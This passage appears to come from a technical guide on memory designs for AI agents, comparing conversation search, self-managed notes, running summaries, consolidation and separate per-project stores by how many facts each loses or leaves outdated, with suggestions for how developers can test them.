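The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for four systems using GPT-6 Luna after 50 sessions.

| Memory | Facts lost from the store | Accuracy lost on the facts that remained | Changed facts answered with an old value |
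|---|---|---|---|
| Search of full conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeated consolidation | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Repeated consolidation almost eliminated outdated answers, but it also lost nearly all the facts that had never changed, so its 17-point figure covers only the few it kept. The self-managed notes did well on all three measures with this model but lost 76% of the facts with the older GPT-4o-mini. A developer should therefore repeat the test after changing the model that writes the memory.

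Consolidating less often reduces the damage. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests, updating the lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one raised accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0%. Raw solutions still scored higher, and Zhang and colleagues recommend them as a baseline for any such system.

Keeping the original messages makes it possible to repair a bad summary. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, which stores the originals beneath each summary so that the agent can open them when it needs a detail. Hippocam scored 77.6% on LoCoMo, compared with 67.5% for the best of six other systems. These scores are for whole systems, so they don't measure how much the originals contributed. To test this more directly, a developer can ask questions about details in the originals and count how often the agent reads the summary without opening them.

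### Separate stores

A developer can also give each person or project its own store. Inhar (2026) argues in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* that this limits which answers an update can change. If the agent consults a project's store for 5% of questions, rewriting that store can change at most 5% of the agent's answers, as long as the update doesn't alter which store each question goes to.

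Zhang and colleagues' results support keeping lessons from different tasks separate. Across 15 kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, agents scored 203 points higher with memories built for one task at a time than with a memory built from all the tasks so far. An automated judge found about five times as many overgeneralised lessons in the combined memory.

Splitting memories into separate stores deletes nothing, but the agent can miss a fact by searching the wrong store. If the family store has Marta's new address in Porto and the travel store still has her old one in Lisbon, the agent may search the travel store when asked about visiting her. The two addresses can also still compete if they are in the same store. A developer can measure how often the agent searches the store that holds the target memory, then repeat a sample of questions with a search across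 all the stores. Questions that the agent answers correctly only with the wider search show where the split is causing it to miss facts.
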